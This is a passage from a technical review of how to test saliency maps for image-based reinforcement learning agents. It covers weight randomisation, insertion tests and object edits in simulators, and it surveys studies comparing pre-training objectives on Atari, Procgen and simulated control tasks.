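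A separate mask for each object avoids much of this difficulty. In our example, agent A's 34% could lie entirely on the paddle, and a single mask would hide that. With separate shares for the ball, paddle, texture and remaining space, readers can decide for themselves which regions are relevant. The masks should be final before anyone sees a map, and it helps to repeat the scoring with wider and narrower margins. The ball and paddle cover only 20 pixels, so a tight mask would raise the highest possible enrichment from 35 to 353. Enrichments from studies with different masks are therefore not comparable.

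A low share of saliency inside the mask can mean that the agent relies on something outside it or that the method has put the saliency in the wrong place. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical score they could think of distinguishes a faulty model from a faulty attribution method. To tell which explanation is right, we have to change the objects and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

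## Testing the maps by changing the image

A saliency map is a hypothesis about which parts of an image an agent relies on. If 34% of the saliency falls on the ball, we should expect the agent to act differently when the ball changes, and we can test this by changing the ball. Researchers rarely run such tests. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that 11 papers had supported with saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

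### Why a map is only a hypothesis

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to test attribution maps by changing the image. It covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the output from the baseline, and linear if the attributions for the sum of two functions are the sums of their separate attributions. The paper shows that no rule for reading such attributions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to small changes to the image.

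Integrated gradients can give a region the same attribution in two agents that respond differently when the region changes. Suppose the ball's brightness is a single input, ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Agent A's logit for "up" rises linearly from 0 to 1 over that range, while agent B's rises from 0 to 1 by half brightness and then stays flat. With a black baseline, the ball's attribution is 1 in both agents. But dimming the ball from 1 to 0.8 lowers A's logit to 0.8 and leaves B's unchanged.

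The theorem assumes that the network could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily satisfy, and that the changes in question stop short of the baseline. It describes the worst case, so it does not show that any particular agent's map is wrong. It does not cover blurring or SARFA, which are not complete, and it does not apply to plain gradients when the changes are very small, since gradients measure the effect of such changes. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on image data, however, every method they tested was close to random guessing. They also prove that a simpler approach works, which is to state precisely which change we care about, make that change repeatedly and record the output.

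Some researchers now include this warning when they publish maps. In *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras*, Dunion and Albrecht (2024) trained simulated robot arms with an auxiliary loss that separates what all the cameras show from what only one shows. They cite the theorem and include maps based on integrated gradients "for completeness". One map, for the part of the representation specific to the front camera, highlighted the edge of the table. It is still unknown whether the policy relies on that edge, but recolouring it would help to find out.

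### Randomising the weights

The weakest useful test of a map is whether it depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and computed a new map after each step. If the map barely changes, it cannot be showing anything the network learned. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed the same even when every weight was random.

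Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The new map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs of the attributions, but not when they took absolute values. Saliency shares use absolute values, so this matters for comparing agents. If our ball-and-paddle game had no texture, integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the ball and paddle a 100% share even in a network with random weights.

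When comparing training objectives, it helps to randomise the policy and the encoder separately. If the share on the ball stays at 34% when we randomise only the policy, that share reflects what the encoder responds to and is little evidence of what the trained policy uses. This test differs from the control with a random frozen encoder, where we still train a policy on top of the encoder.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. The equivalent for behaviour cloning is to shuffle the expert's actions among the frames. The ball's position is then unrelated to the recorded action, so a map that still highlights the ball probably reflects how visible the ball is.

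Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, which would change a gradient map whether or not the original was accurate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared a vision transformer's maps before and after randomizing its weights, found little similarity, and concluded that the highlighted regions were what the model sees. That conclusion goes too far, because a map can depend on every weight in the network and still highlight the wrong object.

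### Uncovering pixels in order of saliency

Deletion and insertion tests check whether the highest-scoring pixels affect the output. A deletion test covers the most salient pixels first, and the output should fall quickly if the map is good. An insertion test starts with the whole frame covered and uncovers pixels in the same order, and the output should rise quickly if the map is good. The score for each test is the area under the curve of output against the fraction of pixels covered or uncovered.

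Suppose our agent gives "up" a probability of 0.8 on the full frame and 0.33 on a black one, and needs to see both the ball and the paddle to prefer "up". We uncover 84 pixels at a time, so the whole frame takes 84 steps. If a map ranks the ball and paddle first, the probability reaches 0.8 at the first step and averages 0.80 over the test. If another map ranks all 5,000 texture pixels above them, the probability stays at 0.33 for 59 steps and averages 0.47.

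Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied weight randomisation and insertion to five perturbation methods. They trained one DQN agent on each of four Atari games and used 1,000 frames per game. Two of the methods were SARFA and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The other three were occlusion, which covers one square patch at a time; RISE, which covers random parts of the frame and averages the results; and LIME, which divides the frame into segments and fits a simple model to the agent's outputs with different segments removed.

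Most of the methods passed the weight-randomisation test, but blurring failed. Its maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which most directly determines the action. Covering areas in black instead of blurring them did not help, but scoring only the chosen action's output did. This supports the objection that motivated SARFA, that the blurring score mixes changes in all the actions. LIME's maps kept the same edges after randomisation, probably because the segments did not change.

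Huber and colleagues left out deletion because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. For insertion, they covered frames with either black or random noise. They measured the Q-value of the chosen action, which mostly reflects how good the position is, and its advantage, which reflects how much better that action is than the alternatives. The table lists the best method in each test, with its average area under the curve and, in brackets, the area for a random map.

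| Test | Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | LIME 1.11 (0.56) |
| Advantage, black | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) |
| Q-value, noise | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) |
| Advantage, noise | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) | Blurring 0.38 (0.40) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

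SARFA scored highest on the advantage test in three games when the covering was black, as its design would suggest. When the covering was noise, a random map scored higher than every method on this test in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Scores depended heavily on whether the map and the test used the same kind of covering. When Huber and colleagues used noise to make SARFA's maps, its score on the noisy advantage test in Pac-Man rose from −0.74 to 1.12, but its scores on the black tests fell to about the level of random maps.

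Insertion scores therefore help us choose a method for a given agent and kind of change. They are less useful for ranking agents, because a half-covered frame is unlike anything in the game, and two agents may respond to it differently for reasons unrelated to the ball. They can still show when comparing two agents' saliency shares would be unfair, such as when a method's maps score better than random maps for the contrastive agent but not for the reconstruction agent.

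### Changing one object in the simulator

The strongest test changes an object in the game and measures what the agent does. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters edit the game state before it draws the frame. They trained agents with A2C on Breakout and Amidar and computed three kinds of map, based on gradients, blurring, and masking whole objects.

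In Breakout, the agent's saliency was high at a tunnel in the wall of bricks, which seems to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. Saliency evidently depended on the tunnel's location, not just its presence. But the experiment measured changes in the map rather than in the agent's actions, so the agent may still aim at tunnels in the place where it usually digs them.

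In a more direct test, the researchers altered the displayed score in Amidar, which was often as salient as the player's own character. They reset it to zero every few steps, changed it to random numbers, fixed it at one value, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes reduced the agent's reward to some degree, usually because it died early, so the agent did rely on the score, as the map suggested. But the score's saliency followed much the same course in every condition, so it was of little use for predicting how much each change would reduce the reward. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27 for object-based maps and slightly negative for maps made by blurring. Even the positive correlations may be partly artificial, because the researchers set saliency to zero after a death.

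Atrey and colleagues also noticed that enemies close to the player seemed more salient, which would make sense if the agent were avoiding them. Across 1,000 frames, object-based saliency had no consistent relationship with distance. Blurring-based saliency fell slightly with distance for all five enemies, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations for blurring ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The pattern seen during play probably came from something else that varied with distance.

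Some forms of reliance only appear when we change two things together. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tested a PPO agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 situations from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, changing only whether the diamond and the pickaxe were present. The agent's value function valued the version with both most highly in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. A similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe gave the same result in 87.7% of 6,567 cases. Replacing a ripe plant with an unripe one lowered the value in 99.3% of 1,883 cases.

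Changing only the pickaxe could have been misleading. Naderi and colleagues found that the value function predicts a lower value when the inventory is fuller, because a fuller inventory means fewer rewards remain. They swapped the inventories of early and late situations from the same episode, and in 89.1% of 10,000 episodes both situations had a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one. A pickaxe can therefore lower the predicted value when no diamond is in view and raise it when one is.

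These results are a good model for designing tests, but they provide little evidence about saliency in images. The agent received a symbolic description of the scene instead of pixels, and the study used one training seed. It also measured the value function, which may depend on different things than the policy does. Replacing the diamond with stone was not entirely neutral, because stone is also useful.

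### A protocol for comparing objectives

We can compare agents trained with different objectives on our ball-and-paddle game by saving 1,000 game states and showing every agent the same edited frames.

1. Swap the background. Replace the texture with one from another episode and leave the ball and paddle alone. The best action does not change, so any change in the agent's action shows that it relies on the background.
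2. Displace the task object. Move the ball from above the paddle to the same distance below it, so that the best action changes from "up" to "down". If the agent receives several frames at once, move the ball in all of them, or its apparent speed will change too.
3. Record the change in action. For action probabilities $\pi(a \mid x)$ before the edit and $\pi(a \mid x')$ after it, a convenient measure is

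$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x) - \pi(a \mid x')\big|,$$

which runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. If the probabilities of up, stay and down go from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), $D$ is 0.5. We should also record how often the most probable action changes and, for displacement, whether it changes to the right one.

4. Record the return. Play full games with unfamiliar backgrounds, and others in which the picture shows the ball ten pixels away from its true position. An agent that steers by the ball should now miss it. Compare each agent's return with its own return in the normal game.

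Experiments should measure the return as well as action changes, because an agent can change its action in many frames without affecting the return, or in only a few and lose the point. As with saliency shares, each agent should contribute one average per edit. A policy with memory may still be acting on frames from before the edit, so the edit should begin at the start of the episode.

Suppose this protocol gives the following averages for agents trained with two objectives. The maps come from the blurring method, and in this version of the game, the brightness of the whole texture changes between episodes.

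| Agent's objective | Saliency on ball and paddle | Frames where a background swap changes the action |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 30% | 3% |
| Contrastive | 70% | 25% |

The contrastive agent looks less distracted by the background than the reconstruction agent in the maps, but more distracted in the background swap. Both results could be accurate if the contrastive agent responds to the average brightness of the whole texture. Blurring a small patch hardly changes that average, so the texture gets almost no saliency, but swapping in a brighter texture changes the average and therefore the action. The reconstruction agent might respond to the texture's roughness, which blurring removes. Every texture in the game is similarly rough, so a swap would have little effect on that agent.

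The swap is the relevant evidence of how the agents will cope with new backgrounds, and the reconstruction agent is the better choice for that purpose. But its map suggests that it may react badly to an out-of-focus camera.

### Unnatural images and redundant cues

An edit can change the policy's output just because the edited image looks strange. Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring or masking produces images the game would never draw, and that the network's response to them may not be meaningful. Editing the game's state and redrawing the frame avoids most of this problem, but can still create a situation that never occurs in play. If we delete the ball, for example, the agent may behave as it does between points. Moving the ball is usually safer. Making an edit of the same size in an empty part of the frame shows how much the agent reacts to edits in general.

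This problem can bias a comparison of objectives, because training may have made some kinds of edit more familiar to one agent than to another. Suppose the contrastive encoder learned from images with randomly erased patches and the reconstruction encoder did not. A black patch over the background may then disturb the reconstruction agent more, even if neither agent relies on what the background normally shows.

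Natural edits can also change more than we intended. Moving the ball to change its height also changes its distance from the paddle and the wall. Atrey and colleagues call such edits "fat-hand" interventions. We can reduce the problem by moving the ball in several ways that share only the change in height.

Redundant cues cause the opposite error, where an edit has no effect even though the agent uses the object. Suppose a Pong agent moves up if either the ball or the opponent's paddle is high. The probability of "up" is 0.8 with both visible, stays at 0.8 if we remove either one, and drops to 0.33 only if we remove both. Testing one object at a time would suggest that the agent relies on neither. It would also make this agent look less reliant on the ball than an agent whose encoder discards the opponent's paddle. Crossing the edits, as Naderi and colleagues did, solves this by testing the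 agent with both objects, each one alone, and neither.

Attribution methods also have trouble with redundant cues. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features vary together almost perfectly (are collinear), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Their remedy is to average attributions over an ensemble of models. In a comparison of agents, averaging could hide a real difference between seeds, since some agents may steer by the ball and others by the opponent.

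### Choosing what to change

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are better for exploring than for explaining. Maps add little once we have decided which object to test. Computing a map by blurring takes hundreds of forward passes per frame, whereas swapping the background and moving the ball takes three, including one for the original frame. But a frame may contain dozens of objects, and testing every pair in combination would take thousands of edits, so maps can help us choose what to test. Few people would have thought to alter the displayed score in Amidar if the maps had not highlighted it.

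Atrey and colleagues recommend making a map testable by writing down which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. For our game, we might write that the ball is salient because the agent has learned its height, so the agent will follow the ball when we move it. We should also edit some regions with low saliency, or we would miss an agent like the contrastive one above, which relies on the brightness of a background that is almost blank in its map.

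## What comparisons in games and simulated control have found

Published comparisons give fairly good evidence that the training objective changes what an encoder responds to, but much weaker evidence that it changes which regions the finished agent relies on. The two largest studies compared objectives, one on ten imitation tasks and the other on 65 Atari games. Both measured scores thoroughly, but their maps of important image regions cover only a few frames and describe encoders rather than policies. Smaller studies mapped whole agents or altered their input images, but usually had less control over how the agents differed.

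### One objective, two different maps

Chen and colleagues pre-trained encoders on five objectives and fine-tuned each one by behaviour cloning, with at least five seeds per task. Two objectives involve generating an image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) reconstructs the current frame, and a dynamics model predicts the next frame from the current one and the action. Two others are contrastive. SimCLR matches augmented views of one frame, and temporal CPC matches frames eight steps apart. The fifth objective is inverse dynamics. The ten tasks are three in simulated robot control, four Procgen games with randomly generated levels, and three from MAGICAL, a benchmark in which the agent moves among coloured shapes and regions.

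The researchers published gradient maps of the SimCLR encoder for two of these tasks. The encoder responded mostly to the foreground in finger-spin, where a simulated finger must spin an object, and mostly to the background in CoinRun. The researchers explain that the boundary between terrain and background in CoinRun is easy to detect and moves quickly as the agent runs, so its shape helps to tell frames apart. Obstacles and gold help less, although they matter more for the game. In finger-spin, the background hardly changes, so only the foreground distinguishes one frame from another.

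We would expect this from the InfoNCE loss, because an encoder can lower it by using whichever features most easily distinguish the frames in a batch. The same objective can therefore favour the foreground or the background, depending on which varies more between those frames. To predict what a contrastive encoder will keep, we need to look at a sample of the training images as well as the loss.

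The maps only weakly support the explanation, because Chen and colleagues did not show maps for the other four objectives or for an untrained network, which might also respond to a sharp boundary between terrain and sky. They also suggest that the background shapes crowd out cues such as the distance to an obstacle. We could test this by training a probe to predict the obstacle's position from the SimCLR representation and from the others.

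The agent's scores on new levels don't show the drop that should have followed if the encoder had lost obstacles. The SimCLR agent's average return was 6.8, compared with 6.7 for behaviour cloning with augmentation and no pre-training. Average returns for all five objectives were between 6.3 and 7.0, while the expert that the agents imitated averaged 8.7.

The scores also don't show that the background was harmless. The maps describe the encoder after 5,000 batches of pre-training. Behaviour cloning then updated the whole network for a million batches, so the finished agent may have relied on different regions. The agent without pre-training may also have relied on the background, because it learned from 100 levels, and Hilton and colleagues found that CoinRun agents trained on that many levels responded to irrelevant background objects. Testing the finished agents with swapped backgrounds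 would show whether either of them relied on the background.

To see what the VAE encoder kept in CoinRun, Chen and colleagues also plotted its representations of seven expert games in two dimensions. Frames with similar expected returns formed clusters, but frames that called for the same action did not. They suggest that expected return depends on coarse features, such as being close to the wall at the end of the level, while the right action depends on fine local detail. This fits the idea that reconstruction favours whatever changes many pixels. But successive frames look alike and have similar expected returns, whereas the expert's action can change from one frame to the next. The plot might therefore show clusters by return even if the encoder had kept nothing especially relevant to return.

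### Augmentation changed more than the objective did

The table gives average scores for some of the tasks. The last four columns show agents that had a pre-trained encoder and were also trained with augmentation during behaviour cloning. MatchRegions is a MAGICAL task, and its scores come from a test version with changed colours.

| Task | No augmentation | Augmentation only | SimCLR | Inverse dynamics | VAE | Dynamics |
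|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, new levels | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Fruitbot, new levels | 2.2 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 15.6 | 13.2 | −3.0 |
| Reacher | 452 | 874 | 907 | 890 | 880 | 774 |
| Finger-spin | 940 | 730 | 726 | 748 | 751 | 718 |
| MatchRegions, new colours | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

On Fruitbot, augmentation raised the score on new levels by 11.5 points, while the best objective added only 1.9 more. The augmentations were mild: shifts of up to 5% of the image, rotations of up to 5 degrees, slight blur and small changes in hue.

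In finger-spin, augmentation lowered the score from 940 to 730. Chen and colleagues point out that the relevant objects stay in place, so learning to tolerate shifts doesn't help, and that the best action depends on the finger's angle, so learning to tolerate rotation hurts. Yet the SimCLR saliency map looked right in this task. An encoder can respond strongly to the finger while representing its angle poorly, and a saliency map would not reveal this because it shows only where the encoder responds.

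The dynamics objective had the largest negative effect. On Fruitbot, the agent pre-trained with it scored −3.0 on new levels and 3.2 on the training levels, where cloning with augmentation scored 18.3. A million batches of cloning did not undo the effect of 5,000 batches of pre-training. Reliance on unfamiliar backgrounds cannot fully explain this result, because the agent also failed on levels it had trained on. The pre-trained weights may have been a bad starting point for cloning.

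In MatchRegions with new colours, all five objectives beat augmentation alone, scoring 0.66 to 0.71 against 0.53. With new shapes, all five did worse than augmentation alone (0.60 to 0.64 against 0.70). Objectives as different as SimCLR and a VAE changed the score in the same direction by about the same amount, so the cause is probably something they share. In MAGICAL, they shared extra recordings of random play that the other agents did not have.

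How an objective is used in training can matter as much as which objective is chosen. Inverse dynamics gave the best Fruitbot score in the table as a pre-training objective, but 3.3 as an auxiliary loss during cloning. On MoveToCorner, another MAGICAL task, temporal CPC scored 0.80 as a pre-training objective and 0.02 as an auxiliary loss. On the three robot-control tasks, however, nearly every objective beat augmentation alone when used as an auxiliary loss. We can learn little from a pre-trained encoder's saliency map about an agent trained jointly on the same objective.

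### Fifty Atari games and one frozen encoder

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same convolutional network, a ResNet-50, with each of twelve objectives, using the same two augmentations and 10 million transitions from DQN agents playing 50 Atari games. They then froze the encoder and trained a new policy for each test game, either by cloning 50,000 frames of expert play or by 50,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The test games were the 50 training games, ten similar ones, and five with unfamiliar rules, such as Othello and a game of arithmetic problems.

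This design meets most of the conditions for attributing a difference to the training objective, and it includes a random frozen encoder as a control. Training time is one exception, because the researchers stopped training early for some objectives. They trained the contrastive method that matches two views for 20 passes through the data and behaviour cloning for 100.

The next table gives scores for seven of the encoders, averaged over the middle half of the runs. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a reference agent. The reference is DQN for familiar and similar games but the stronger Rainbow for unfamiliar ones, so scores are comparable within a column but not between columns.

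| Pre-training objective | Cloning: familiar | Cloning: similar | Cloning: unfamiliar | RL: familiar | RL: similar | RL: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random, frozen) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Masked autoencoding | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Contrast between two views | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Contrast over time | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
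| Behaviour cloning | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Value learning | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that objectives which learn general features from images and video help on all kinds of games, while task-specific objectives, which use actions or rewards, help mainly on games like the ones in pre-training. Their cloning results roughly fit this, with value learning best on familiar games, behaviour cloning best on similar ones and contrast over time best on unfamiliar ones. But inverse dynamics, which they count as task-specific, did practically as well as contrast over time on the unfamiliar games.

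The reinforcement-learning results fit less well. Another version of value learning had the highest score on the similar games (0.18), and contrast over time no longer led on the unfamiliar ones. There were also only five unfamiliar games. After cloning, every encoder, including the random one, beat the reference agent at Othello, and none reached 4% of its score in the tile-stacking game Klax, so the ranking depends mostly on the other three games.

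Kim and colleagues computed Eigen-CAM maps on single frames from a few games to see what the encoders had learned. In Space Invaders, the encoders trained by behaviour cloning and value learning concentrated on the player's ship, while the one trained by contrast over time did not. The same was true in Assault, a similar shooting game that was not in the pre-training data. The researchers say this supports their view that task-specific knowledge carries over to games that look different but play alike. In further maps, including some from Boxing and Pong, they found that encoders trained only on still images had trouble picking out the relevant objects, and that training on video, actions or rewards helped.

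One would expect something similar from the losses. The best action in a shooting game depends on where the ship is, so both cloning and value learning need the ship's position. Contrast over time only requires the encoder to pick out, from the 512 frames in a batch, the one that came three steps after a given frame. If every batch drew evenly on all 50 games, recognising the game would supply 5.6 of the 9 bits needed to tell the 512 frames apart, and the encoder could do that from the scenery alone. The rest could come from anything that distinguishes one moment from another, including the arrangement of the enemies.

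If focusing on the ship explained the transfer, the encoders that focused on it should have scored higher on the mapped games. Surround, the third game in the main set of maps, is one of the five unfamiliar games.

| Game and training of the policy | Random encoder | Contrast over time | Behaviour cloning | Value learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, cloning | 191 | 179 | 266 | 264 |
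| Space Invaders, RL | 327 | 275 | 289 | 367 |
| Assault, cloning | 415 | 623 | 759 | 703 |
| Assault, RL | 608 | 454 | 371 | 461 |
| Surround, cloning | −10.0 | −9.1 | −9.1 | −9.0 |
| Surround, RL | −9.9 | −9.8 | −9.7 | −9.8 |

After cloning, they scored higher in Space Invaders and Assault. After reinforcement learning on Assault, the encoder pre-trained by behaviour cloning did worst of the four, and the random encoder did best. The encoders were frozen, so their Eigen-CAM maps are the same after either kind of training. Each score averages only three seeds, and results on single games are noisy, but we evidently cannot tell from an encoder's map how well a policy will do with it.

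Eigen-CAM does not use the policy, and there are reasons to expect these maps to differ from what the agents relied on. The encoder outputs a 6 by 6 grid, so each position covers 14 by 14 pixels, and the map cannot separate the ship from a shot just above it. The policy also begins by multiplying each grid position by weights learned for that game, so it can suppress a position that the map highlights. One frame per game is also very little evidence, because Schäfer and colleagues found large differences between images when they mapped encoders for modern video games. Kim and colleagues released their encoders, so other researchers could train policies on them, compute maps for the chosen action instead, and move the ship to check the result.

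### Small objects and masked images

The same experiments provide evidence about masked autoencoding, which does little to train an encoder to store the position of an object that fits inside one patch. Kim and colleagues sorted the familiar and similar games by the size of their objects. They then compared masked methods with contrastive ones, using one of each trained on still images and one of each trained on video. The masked methods did relatively badly in games with small objects and relatively well in games with large ones.

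| Game (object size) | Masked, images | Contrastive, images | Masked, video | Contrastive, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (small) | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Pong (small) | −19.9 | −20.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |
| Kung-Fu Master (large) | 1,696 | 288 | 9,548 | 3,971 |

These are scores after cloning. In Pong, the image-based methods both lost nearly every point, so only the video-based pair is informative.

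Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to masking, because a mask can cover a tiny object completely. Their version of the masked-image method hides parts of the encoder's output grid rather than parts of the image. It hides 90% of the grid's 36 positions, so the decoder has to redraw the frame from about four. If none of those four contains information about the ball, the decoder cannot place it.

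But the masked methods, unlike the contrastive ones, also reconstruct pixels, and squared pixel error gives a small object little weight even without a mask. An ordinary autoencoder, trained on the same data with nothing hidden, would help separate the effect of masking from that of reconstruction. If it also did badly in Breakout and well in Kung-Fu Master, reconstruction would be the cause.

Whichever explanation is right, this comparison is some of the best evidence in these studies that the training objective affects which objects an agent can use. The encoders were frozen, the pattern covers 60 games, and the researchers had a reason to expect it. They found it using scores and a classification of the games, without saliency maps. The comparison does not show whether the masked encoders lost the small objects entirely or represented them in a form the policies could not easily use.

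### Inverse dynamics kept more than its loss requires

An inverse-dynamics encoder should keep the paddle and may drop the ball, as Rakelly and colleagues' encoder dropped the falling fruit. The Atari results don't show that the ball was lost. In Breakout, where an agent must follow the ball to play well, policies trained by behaviour cloning on Kim and colleagues' frozen inverse-dynamics encoder scored 16.8. The score was 7.0 with an encoder pre-trained by contrast over time, 22.5 with one pre-trained by behaviour cloning and 1.1 with a random encoder. In Pong, which was not in the pre-training data, inverse dynamics scored 3.0, higher than both versions of value learning. The Pong result is weaker evidence that the encoder kept the ball, because a Pong agent might steer by the opponent's paddle, which Breakout doesn't have.

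One reason the encoder could have kept the ball is that its output is larger than its input. The input is four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and the output is 2,048 numbers at each of 36 positions, or 73,728. The encoder also had no penalty on extra information like the one Rakelly and colleagues used, so nothing forced it to discard the ball. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because policies using the random encoder, which is the same size, could barely play.

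The other is who was playing when the data were recorded. Rakelly and colleagues used random moves, so the fruit's position was unrelated to the action. The DQN agents that recorded the Atari data had learned to play at least somewhat, and when a player follows the ball, its position helps predict the action. Training would then also favor representing the ball in a form that is easy to use. Training the same encoder on random play would show how much the player matters, and a probe for the ball's position would test directly whether the encoder kept it.

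Chen and colleagues' Fruitbot result supports the same conclusion, since the game's robot has to collect fruit and inverse-dynamics pre-training gave the best score. This evidence is weaker, because a million batches of behaviour cloning could have restored any information about the fruit that pre-training had discarded.

Inverse dynamics should be most useful when the images contain distractors that the agent cannot influence. The imitation method of Li and colleagues, which combines inverse dynamics with value prediction, provides a test. The learner's images contained disturbances, such as white noise, that were absent from the expert's recordings. The learner received no reward from the task and was instead rewarded for producing representations similar to the expert's. The method measured similarity in two ways. One paired the frames of whole trajectories so that the total distance between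 them was as small as possible. The other used a discriminator, a network trained to tell the expert's representations and actions from the learner's.

With this reward, the learner's success is an indirect test of what the encoder kept. If the representation still contained the noise, the discriminator could identify every learner frame by the noise alone. Its output would then be the same whether the robot stood or fell, and the learner could not use it to improve. Near-expert performance in most environments therefore suggests that the encoder suppressed much of the noise.

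This result does not prove that the encoder removed the disturbance. The trajectory distance can tolerate some noise, because a disturbance that adds the same amount to every comparison leaves the best match unchanged. The value loss also trained the encoder and may have contributed to the result. Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of the rival method SeMAIL to the difficulty of predicting high-dimensional images, but the two methods differ in more than the objective that trains the encoder. A fairer test of the objective would keep this reward scheme and replace only the inverse-dynamics loss.

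### Do curious agents look more widely?

Agents can also differ in what they earn reward for. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five agents on ten levels of CoinRun for a million steps each. Two were standard DQN and PPO agents. The other three also received a curiosity reward, which is high when a learned model predicts badly and so encourages the agent to seek unfamiliar situations. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), the model predicts the representation of the next frame, and the encoder that produces these representations learns partly by inverse dynamics. In Random Network Distillation (RND), the model predicts the output of a fixed random network. The fifth agent combined RND with a transformer.

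Pandev computed Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation maps at five points in training and reported how much of the frame the Grad-CAM maps covered.

| Agent | Grad-CAM coverage |
|---|---|
| ICM | 37.6% |
| Transformer with RND | 35.2% |
| RND | 33.0% |
| PPO | 31.5% |
| DQN | 28.1% |

The three curiosity-driven agents had the broadest maps. Pandev concludes that curiosity makes agents attend to more of the scene. Pandev also describes the ICM agent as gradually concentrating on platform edges and collectibles, while DQN's maps remained noisy.

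The table gives no seeds or error bars, and the gap between RND and PPO is only 1.5 percentage points. The agents also differ in learning algorithm and, for the transformer, in architecture. DQN earned consistently low rewards, so its maps may mostly reflect poor play. Curiosity changes which parts of a level an agent visits, and so which images it learns from. Pandev does not state whether the ICM policy used the encoder trained by inverse dynamics, so we cannot connect the ICM maps to that loss.

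Broad maps are also hard to interpret. Pandev treats high coverage as a sign of good perception, whereas *R2-Dreamer* treats concentration on the target as the good result. Pandev calls DQN's saliency both narrow and diffuse. Coverage can't show which description is right, because a map that covers 28% of the frame could highlight the player and nearby platforms or empty sky. Masks for the player, obstacles and coin would have made the comparison much more informative.

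In a second part of the study, Pandev trained a separate autoencoder on the frames that each agent had visited, and found clearer reconstructions and better-separated clusters for ICM than for DQN. These results reflect the autoencoders and the variety of frames in each collection, but they don't show what the agents' own encoders kept.

### Separating colour from shape

Dunion and colleagues went further than most by building the irrelevant cue into the training images and then changing it. In each of their simulated control tasks, the robot has one of two bodies, A or B, which differ in the lengths or positions of their parts and so need different control. During training, body A is blue in 95% of its episodes and green in the rest, and body B is the reverse. An agent that identified the body by colour alone would be right 95% of the time in training, but only 5% of the time if the colours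 were reversed and 50% if they were assigned at random. Neither change would affect an agent that identified the body by the lengths or positions of its parts.

Their auxiliary loss, CMID, tries to keep colour and shape in separate components of the representation. It cannot simply require the components to be independent, because colour and shape really do go together in the training data. It instead minimises a conditional mutual information,

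$$I\big(z_t^{n};\, z_t^{-n} \mid z_{t-1}^{n},\, a_{t-1}\big),$$

where $z_t^{n}$ is one component of the representation at time $t$, $z_t^{-n}$ is all the others, and $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action. The quantity is zero when the other components reveal nothing about this one beyond what its own previous value and the previous action already reveal. The previous value already reflects which body the robot has, so the loss does not penalise the encoder for the fact that colour and shape go together.

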